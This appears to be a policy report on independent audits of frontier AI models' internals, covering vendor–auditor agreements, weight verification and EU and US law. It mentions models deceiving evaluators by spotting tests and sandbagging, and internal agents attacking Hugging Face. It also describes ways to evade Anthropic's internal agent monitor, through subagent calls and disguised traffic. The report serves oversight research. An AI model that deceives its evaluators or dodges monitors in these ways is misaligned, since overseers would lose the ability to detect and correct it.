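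### Matching the audited model to the product

All this effort would be wasted if the vendor put a well-behaved version of its coding agent in the enclave and sold customers a different one. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that an enclave lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if someone has established which weights those are. The software hashes in Google's pilot covered everything from the firmware up to the application, but Google sent in the weights separately, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that they matched the weights used in its public service.

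The first half of a remedy is for the enclave to compute a hash of the weights as they load and include it in the signed result. A hash reveals essentially nothing about the weights, so the vendor can let the auditor publish it. The report would then apply to one exact set of weights, and the vendor couldn't later claim that it covered another.

It is much harder to show that customers are getting the same weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed audit results, which users could check against the model they are talking to. That model would also have to run in an enclave to supply its own signed hash. *OpenPcc* (2026) suggests that the overhead can be small. Its system for serving models from enclaves keeps a tamper-proof log of the software, and in tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama it added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time per request, not counting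 the slowdown from the hardware itself.

An application can be checked in the same way as a model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. The enclave signs each output, so an applicant could check which version assessed their proposal. For the coding agent, the policy would also have to name the agent's tools and filters.

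A vendor that doesn't want to serve every customer from an enclave could submit to spot checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which devices on the network cables record what goes in and out, and the operator commits to those records before knowing which ones the inspectors will choose. The inspectors then pick some at random and examine them on isolated machines, for example by rerunning the computation. If a vendor used a different model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those requests about 95% of the time. The inspectors would need to allow for the small numerical differences that the same model can produce on different hardware.

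*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI hardware that could prove an evaluation ran on the relevant model, without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test to the vendor. Auditors can't rely on this yet, because vendors would first have to install the hardware.

In an activation-level audit, the audited software contains code for reading activations that the product doesn't need, so a single hash of everything would never match the product's. The auditor needs separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software. It can then confirm that the weights match and test whether the extra code changes the model's replies. To save money, vendors may also serve a compressed copy of a model, with each weight stored less precisely. That copy would have a different hash and might behave slightly differently,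 so the auditor should examine the version that customers use.

#### After an update

Any update to the weights produces a new hash, so customers can see that the audit no longer covers the exact model they are using. They can't tell from the hash how much the model has changed, because rounding a single weight differently alters the hash as completely as retraining the whole model.

Separate hashes at least show which part has changed. If only the system prompt has changed, the probe's direction stays the same, but the auditor should rerun the transcripts because the new prompt can alter both the replies and the activations. If the weights have changed, the auditor also needs to recalibrate the probe and may have to train a new one.

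An enclave makes these repeat audits easier. The vendor never saw the tests, so the auditor can reuse them without worrying that the vendor trained the new version to pass them. Both sides have already approved the code, so the vendor could load each new version and run the same audit before release. People would still have to review the flagged transcripts, which could take longer than the vendor is willing to wait. If the vendor releases the update first, the registry should list the new version as unaudited until the review ends.

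## What contracts between vendors and auditors allow

An enclave is useful only if the vendor agrees to load its model, and the same agreement usually specifies what the auditor may examine and publish. Vendors have recently let a few outsiders study unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems. Of the agreements described below, only the one between OpenAI and Goodfire clearly covers a model's internals.

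### Auditing without an agreement

An auditor with no special agreement is bound by the same terms of use as any other customer. These terms commonly forbid reverse engineering the service, extracting data from it in bulk, or using its outputs to develop a competing product. The public service never returns activations, and these terms restrict the ways an auditor might try to work around that lack of access.

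The auditor could, for example, train an open model on a large number of the coding agent's replies so that it imitates the agent, and then study the imitation. A competitor would do much the same thing, so this could break the vendor's terms even if the auditor has nothing to sell. Replaying the agent's transcripts through an open model, as AgentDecept did with Gemini's, involves no training and is less likely to cause a dispute. With either method, the activations come from the open model, so they are poor evidence about those in the vendor's model.

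Behavioural tests can also lead a vendor to close an auditor's account, because hundreds of prompts about biological weapons look much the same whether an auditor or a criminal sends them. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed legal and technical safe harbours to protect good-faith evaluators from lawsuits and account suspensions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent in software security, where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it. This paper, from the research institute GovAI, is separate from the one that defined access levels AL1 to AL3.

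A safe harbour, in which a vendor promises not to sue auditors, would remove a good reason for them to avoid difficult tests. But it would protect only the tests they can already run. The public service doesn't return activations, so auditors would still have to negotiate with the vendor to get them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that negotiated agreements also include a safe harbour for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The parties to an activation-level audit would have to define that scope carefully. An auditor who plans to steer a model towards misbehaviour, for instance, should know beforehand whether the vendor accepts this as legitimate testing. The parties also need a plan for court orders, because an auditor's records can become evidence. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

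### Two exercises that covered several vendors

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's tests put the models in simulated difficult or high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. Both companies tested behaviour, which did not require either to show the other any activations.

A rival vendor has the expertise and equipment that most auditors lack, but it also has more to gain than any other outsider from seeing a competitor's internals, and it has an interest in finding faults. Vendors can swap tests much more easily than they can give each other access to internals. Anthropic argued that no single research team could think of all the useful scenarios, which is a good reason for vendors to share scenarios even if they never share activations. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*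 suggests that both companies remained interested in the idea.

METR's exercise in early 2026 was closer to an independent audit of several vendors. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. The answers included unpublished information, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR also held interviews and tested advanced internal models. All four companies let METR publish the report without their approval, though the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

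Four competitors answered the same questions, so METR could compare them. It found, for example, that they differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. But a questionnaire yields only what a vendor knows and is willing to disclose.

METR could check more directly at Anthropic, where a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The system missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Changing one setting also made an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, which made the system much less likely to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed it, since Anthropic didn't know about it.

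Charnock and colleagues mention no reading of activations in any of this work. The exercise still set useful precedents, because four competitors accepted the same auditor and questions, and gave up the right to approve the auditor's conclusions. In a future round, METR could ask each vendor which activation tools it uses on its own models and what error rates it has measured. The answers would show what Apollo's demand for access parity would mean at each company.

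### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for the first three, and Transluce has published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

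| | What it examines | Models and records | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Not listed |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | Yes |
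| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not listed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | Not listed, but includes raw chain of thought |

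A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Charnock and colleagues point out that a vendor can offer checkpoints through the same kind of interface as a released model, so access to a checkpoint doesn't necessarily include its weights. Apollo and METR might therefore only be able to send prompts to the checkpoints and read the replies.

METR has the most freedom within its assignment. It can set its own priorities, as long as it stays within the chosen training run and the agreed access and resources. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

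#### Transluce's terms

Transluce's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December and can run some of their own tools and tests on models that include at least one OpenAI uses only internally. A probe would work only if OpenAI's interface returned activations.

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers would at least find out if OpenAI had refused a request for activations. The published list could also help the next auditor negotiate.

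Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it also lets the vendor turn away an auditor it finds difficult. An independent body could do the security checks instead.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the money, including Transluce, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and desks.

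If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. This is an advantage over an agreement with no route of appeal, although the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

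#### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. According to Von Arx of Nightingale, none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages.

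Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The agreement calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is unrelated to hardware attestation.

An employee might mention in an interview that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If the monitoring logs show a gap, Apollo can report the gap. If Apollo has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that it asked and how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it also means that restricting Apollo's access to records makes its interviews less useful.

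#### Whether Goodfire's work is an audit

OpenAI describes the main objective of Goodfire's work as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work goes on.

On this description, Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI find and fix faults, which isn't auditing. That work could make the models safer, but it wouldn't give customers or regulators independent assurance. Some of what Goodfire publishes could still serve as audit evidence if it tested a specific claim, reported the error rates of its tools, and was free to publish an unfavourable result.

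Other auditors could also cite this arrangement when they ask for access. OpenAI evidently considers it possible to let outsiders analyse its models' internals during training, so it can't easily argue that the risks always rule this out. Apollo or METR could ask to use the same tools, or ask Goodfire to run agreed probes on the checkpoints they are studying. If Goodfire ran the probes, Apollo or METR would interpret and report the results, and the activations would stay with Goodfire and OpenAI.

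#### Apollo's complaint

In September, before the pilots began, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need the same access as employees. It noted that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, which is often all that outside evaluators see.

By December, Apollo was complaining about its pilot with OpenAI. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI describes a broader pilot that includes models, training records, monitoring information, help from staff and computing resources.

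Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI could have provided all of those things for only one part of one training run. But Apollo wanted to answer four questions, about training, tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. That access would help with the question about training but do little for the others. Apollo also planned to work in two stages and to publish a separate report on training incentives, so the disagreement may partly be about how much belongs in the first stage.

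The dispute shows that a list of resources reveals little about the depth of an assessment. An agreement could grant access to "activations" but cover only one layer of one checkpoint, on prompts the vendor chose. An auditor should specify the layers, the versions, who picks the prompts, and whether it can modify activations as well as read them. Outsiders can judge the pilot only because Apollo secured the right to explain its limits publicly, though that right didn't remove the limits.

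### Who decides what gets published

An auditor may be allowed to publish only a little of what they see. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from earlier contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. Under these contracts, confidential information included unreleased models, their outputs, and anything an assessor created or discovered by using them. A model counted as unreleased if the general public couldn't use it on the planned date of publication.

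If an auditor trained a probe on an unreleased version of the coding agent under these terms, the probe, its scores and its error rates would all be confidential, at least until OpenAI released that version. They might still be confidential after the release. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research whose results come from the publicly available version. But the public can use a model without seeing its activations, so OpenAI and the auditor could reasonably disagree about whether the exemption covers results that depend on activations.

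The 2026 terms are better for auditors. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask both auditors to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Both can explain how any removals affected their findings.

Redactions could do a lot of harm to a report on activations. Suppose a probe for lying flags 3% of a coding agent's transcripts, and the vendor has the auditor remove the false-alarm rate and the layer the probe reads because they reveal something about the model's design. Readers then can't tell whether the agent lied in some of those transcripts or all the flags are false alarms. An auditor could reduce this risk by agreeing with the vendor before the work starts that certain figures, such as error rates, will be public.

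The strictest of Transluce's terms prevents it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may want to keep competitors from learning what those models can do. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on internal models, so the public may most need independent findings about the models on which Transluce can't publish. OpenAI's board committee will see the unpublished results. Apollo plans to publish a report that covers internal use, so the same restriction may not apply to every assessor.

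#### The argument over editorial control

These terms followed a dispute in the autumn. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed editorial independence in its published principles. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then cited two people familiar with the discussions as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Another person, familiar with past dealings with the companies, said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property.

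According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it removes confidential information and lets assessors state publicly when it has made substantial changes. Anthropic said its existing evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new organisations while it establishes a relationship with them.

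Anthropic's distinction matters to new auditors. METR's freedom to publish is weak evidence of the terms a new auditor would get, because METR already works with the company. Even a temporary right of approval also covers the period when an auditor most needs to show that it is independent.

When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators disclosed that they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from the company. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions beyond the exclusions they had identified. Changes of emphasis can matter even when no facts are removed, and readers can't judge these changes without seeing the earlier draft. But OpenAI's cooperation also helped the investigators. The company let them return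 to resolve questions about the data, which extended their time on site from the planned two days to six.

#### What Anthropic has offered

Anthropic's published commitments go further than OpenAI's pilots. Amodei has promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He would allow redactions of information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, the company couldn't remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. But a vendor could classify almost any measurement of a model's internals as commercially sensitive.

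METR has already published findings that were probably uncomfortable for Anthropic. In November it reported that the company was using AI to speed up its model development significantly, which, according to NPR, raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors. This is good evidence that METR can publish on a sensitive subject, though the report was about the pace of research and not a model's internals.

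It is still unclear whether Anthropic's evaluators can read activations. They should be able to if they get the same permissions as the staff who used activation tools to assess recent Claude models.

### Working for rival vendors

Each of these agreements is between one vendor and one auditor. An auditor that works for several vendors also has to convince each vendor that the vendor's secrets won't reach the others. Reuters reported that the companies were discussing having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

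Other fields let outsiders read valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues describe how experts in American patent cases inspect a company's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices, where they can't take copies away and someone logs every inspection. An auditor could read activations under similar controls, or leave them in a secure enclave and take out only the scores.

These controls don't affect what people remember. An auditor who learns how one vendor made its agent more honest will still know it at the next vendor, and may act on it without meaning to. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, embedded evaluators could be less of a risk than a vendor's own employees, who may be able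 to move straight to a competitor. That seems right for an evaluator who works with one vendor, but is less convincing for someone whose job is to visit all of them in turn.

Strict separation would also make auditing several vendors slow or expensive. If a typical audit takes six people four months, as Apollo's pilot did, an auditor would need 18 people to audit three vendors at the same time without sharing staff. A single team of six could audit them one after another in a year, but having to wait a year between vendors would extend that to three years, and the first model would be long out of date by the end.

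#### Comparing results across separate teams

Separate teams would still have to produce comparable results. They could agree on a procedure beforehand, develop it on open models, where there are no secrets to protect, and share only agreed figures outside each vendor, such as the percentage of planted lies that a probe detects at a fixed false-alarm rate. This would work well as long as nothing unexpected happened.

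But if the probe catches far more of the planted lies at one vendor than at another, finding out why requires details from both companies. A small group with permission to see both could do it, but it would hold the combination of secrets that the vendors are worried about. The vendors might accept two or three named people more readily than a whole organisation, especially if those people could see the details only in an enclave and agreed not to work for any vendor for some time afterwards.

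Contract terms on who owns the auditor's work can also limit its reuse. Under the 2025 excerpts, OpenAI let assessors reuse their work for research, publication and education, but not commercially. An auditor that developed a probe under such a contract might not be allowed to use it in a paid audit of Anthropic. This is another reason to develop the recipe on open models before signing a contract.

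#### Commercial ties

Goodfire has commercial ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Anthropic invested in its 2025 funding round, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to that report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

Nothing suggests that either connection has influenced Goodfire's research, and turning down such a large sum is some evidence that it values its independence. But if Goodfire compared the two vendors and found either one more honest, readers would have reason to question the result. Goodfire could publish its methods and have another organisation repeat the comparison, but both vendors would have to give that organisation access to their models' internals.

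Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban on auditors with connections to vendors impractical because so few people have the necessary expertise, and they put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Disclosure is probably enough for an individual who once worked at a vendor. A stricter rule would be sensible for an auditor partly owned by one of the companies it compares, since that owner stands to profit from the result.

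Vendors choose their own auditors, which experts told Reuters raises concerns about independence. A vendor may not rehire an auditor whose reports are too harsh, and an auditor that serves several vendors could lose other clients too if they heard about the reports. But such an auditor would depend less on any one client.

### How the pilots compare with GovAI's proposals

Charnock and colleagues published their design for embedded assessments in September 2026, two months before OpenAI's pilots. They want vendors to start with how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents are able and permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. The comparison below uses the terms of the two assessors that have disclosed the most about their agreements.

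| GovAI proposal | Transluce's and Apollo's pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The same access as employees who do similar work | Not met. Transluce calls its access not comparable to an employee's |
| More access on request, unless the vendor gives a specific reason to refuse | Partly met. Transluce can ask and can publish the answer, but OpenAI decides |
| A continuous presence | Not met. The pilots last six weeks and four months |
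| Detailed public reports at least every quarter | Partly met. Transluce plans one report and Apollo two |
| Narrow redactions, with the evaluator in control of the text | Mostly met, except that Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Serious concerns go to the board or a similar body | Met for Transluce |
| The vendor publishes a plan for responding to the findings | No such commitment in Transluce's terms |

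OpenAI's pilots are strongest on how assessors report and escalate findings, and weakest on how much assessors can see and for how long. A short pilot is reasonable. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

The first proposal matters most for an activation-level audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators assessing alignment could receive white-box access to training checkpoints and, where appropriate, the same access as a vendor's senior alignment researchers. OpenAI uses activation probes in its own monitoring and has invited Goodfire to analyse its models' internals, so an evaluator with equal access should be able to use those tools. The published terms for Apollo, METR and Transluce don't show that any of them can.

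A continuous presence would also help more with activations than with most other evidence, because auditors could recalibrate their probes for each new version of a model within days. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, but nuclear plants change slowly and the regulator doesn't have to persuade the owner to let inspectors in. Resident auditors also risk growing too close to the people they assess, so GovAI proposes that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

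#### What the proposals leave open

Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that could make vendors more willing to take part by letting them withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. If a vendor withdrew, the public would learn only that an assessment had taken place. In their final recommendations, they instead favour guarantees that a vendor can't block publication. An auditor comparing several vendors should refuse an exit clause, because the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to use it, and the published comparison would cover only those that had done well.

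The proposals also don't set a common minimum level of access across vendors, a weakness they share with Apollo's access parity. Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates, mainly to save time in negotiations. A shared template could also solve this problem if it had an annex on internals, listing which layers the auditor can read, whether it can steer the model, how much data can leave, and which error rates it can always publish. Vendors could fill in different terms, and readers could see how deeply the auditor was able to examine each vendor's model.

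Vendors don't have to sign such contracts. A company that lets auditors in risks their finding something embarrassing or legally awkward, a risk its competitors can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage vendors from taking part or lead them to allow less access. An auditor who wants to compare all the leading models needs even the least willing vendor to agree, and a better contract gives that vendor little reason to do so.

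## What laws and audit standards require

No law in force in the European Union or the United States gives a private auditor the right to read a model's activations. The closest power belongs to the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to order a vendor to give Commission staff or experts it appoints access to a model. American state laws mostly require vendors to disclose what testing they do, and outside testing at the federal level depends on voluntary agreements.

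### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for their vendors, starting with evaluating the models to identify and mitigate those risks. Article 55 requires the evaluations to reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, but it doesn't mention activations. A vendor's own staff can do all of the evaluation, and one of the Act's explanatory recitals leaves open whether testing is internal or done by independent outsiders.

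The phrase "state of the art" could be read to include activation tools, which Anthropic and OpenAI already use on their own models. If other vendors follow, a regulator could argue that an evaluation of a model's honesty is not state of the art if it ignores the model's internals. A private auditor could not enforce that interpretation.

#### What the Commission can demand

According to *Article 92* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check a vendor's compliance when the information it has already requested isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API lets one program send requests to another.)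 A vendor that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties on vendors began in August 2025 but that the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Eight days after that date, more detailed rules came into force, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These make clear that the Commission can ask for much more than a chance to send prompts. A request may cover the weights, the machines that host the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also cover every level of access that the vendor's employees have.

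Reading activations seems to count as inspecting the system's state, and steering as modifying it, although the word "activations" doesn't appear in the regulation. A vendor could argue that "system state" means an agent's memory and open files, for example, but the Commission could avoid the dispute by asking for the weights. The access employees have is only one of the things the Commission may request, so a vendor couldn't refuse because its own staff had never looked at activations, as it could under Apollo's access parity.

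Other provisions deal with problems that auditors have met in practice:

- The Commission can set minimum speeds for the access it receives. Reading activations in an enclave took nearly five times as long as ordinary use in the test described earlier, so a vendor could otherwise comply on paper with an interface too slow to use.
- It can make the vendor turn off logging that would record the evaluation, as far as this is necessary to protect the tests.
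- A vendor can object to an expert on specified grounds but can't veto the appointment.

These powers would suit an audit of several vendors. The Commission could appoint the same experts for each evaluation and ask each vendor for the same access, and no vendor could opt out. The Commission would still need a legal reason to evaluate each model.

Private auditors gain less from the regulation because the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model and who does it. The experts it chooses have to keep business secrets confidential. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so a hospital choosing between two models might never see them.

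The Commission may also struggle to find independent experts. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with any vendor over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI. This doesn't automatically exclude them, but the organisations with the most experience of closed models are also the ones whose independence is easiest to question. Academics who have worked only on open models would have less trouble showing their independence, but they would be less familiar with the systems under examination.

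#### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but CSET explains that EU regulators will presume that a vendor adhering to it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Vendors that don't sign must still meet Article 55, and the Commission can evaluate their models.

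Unlike the Act, the Code calls for outside evaluation, in Appendix 3.5. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades vendors on safety, vendors must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A vendor is exempt if its model has already been proven comparably safe or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

It is less clear what these evaluators should be able to see. Appendix 3.4 lists activations, gradients, logits and the chain of thought as part of adequate access. Apollo Research treats this list as the standard for in-house evaluators. The Future of Life Institute reads the appendix together with Appendix 3.5 and includes the same items in the access vendors should give outsiders. This reading fits the purpose of Appendix 3.5 better, because outsiders can hardly carry out an equally rigorous evaluation with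 much less access. But the question isn't settled in practice, since Apollo, which regularly deals with vendors over access, still wants the EU to issue guidelines on what state-of-the-art access means.

Even on the more generous reading, evaluators get activations only "as appropriate". The Code's glossary, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, which suggests that activations are part of the minimum. But it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a vendor could withhold activations from an evaluator who doesn't need them.

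An evaluator looking for deception has a much better case for access to a model's internals than one measuring how much the model knows about growing pathogens, who probably doesn't need it. The glossary's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and nearly all the evidence that models recognize tests without saying so in their output comes from their activations.

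The exemption for comparably safe models could leave many updates unexamined by outsiders. A vendor can compare a new model with one of its own earlier models, because vendors are assumed under the Code to know enough about the models they developed. If the earlier model has been through the full assessment and the new one qualifies as similarly safe, no outsider has to examine the new one. This is a problem for activation-level audits, because new weights can change a probe's error rates even when the model behaves much as before.

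The Code also requires outside evaluators to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the vendor. An auditor that earned nearly all its income from one vendor would presumably fail this test, while one with six clients of similar size would have a better chance of passing, which favours auditors who work across vendors.

### The United States

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

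1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The external auditor therefore examines the company's controls and doesn't necessarily examine the model. None of the four layers mentions activations.

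An auditor might still need activations to do the job properly. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents starts with activation probes, so an auditor testing whether this control works should run the probes on transcripts already known to be deceptive and count how many they flag. Another auditor might only confirm that the company has a monitoring policy and that staff follow it. Either approach seems to satisfy the accord.

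The accord originally had no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place, and there is no deadline for them to finish.

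The accord isn't legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. It could still become the basis for a law, since it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and could use those meetings to agree on a common minimum level of access for auditors.

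#### Federal testing

The federal government also tests models itself, with the vendors' consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that this government centre, known as CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let it evaluate models before and after release, and vendors may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. This grey-box access is useful, but it does not let CAISI read the models' activations.

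An order of 2 June then directed agencies to set up a broader, voluntary framework for working with vendors of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, and officials finished the framework by their deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). But Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Private auditors therefore can't check whether the framework gives the government access to model internals, or use it as a model for their own contracts.

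#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large vendors have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to report how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to let an outsider examine the model. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

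The law could still help an auditor indirectly. A vendor that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a vendor promised in its framework to give outside evaluators read access to activations, California's attorney general could enforce that promise. The vendor could later amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

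METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for such a document. It draws mainly on the EU's Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. Its section on independent external assessors would be an obvious place for a commitment about internals.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53 and likewise gives private auditors no right to examine a model. Apollo argues that models' ability to recognize when they are being tested could undermine both laws, because a vendor could honestly report misleading results.

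#### Bills before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by setting up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Vendors would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, and the department could request its code, training data and weights. Someone with the weights can compute any activation, so the government or people working for it could do a full activation-level audit.

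The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a different proposal, which would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a vendor could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind vendors only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

This weakness would be worse for activations than for behavioural tests, because CAISI would have to fit and calibrate new probes for each model before the deadline. The proposal also assumes that a new industry of private assessors will do some of the work. The institute thinks the government might do it faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading vendors.

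Anthropic has its own draft of an AI safety bill, which it circulated confidentially before Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to change that wording. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

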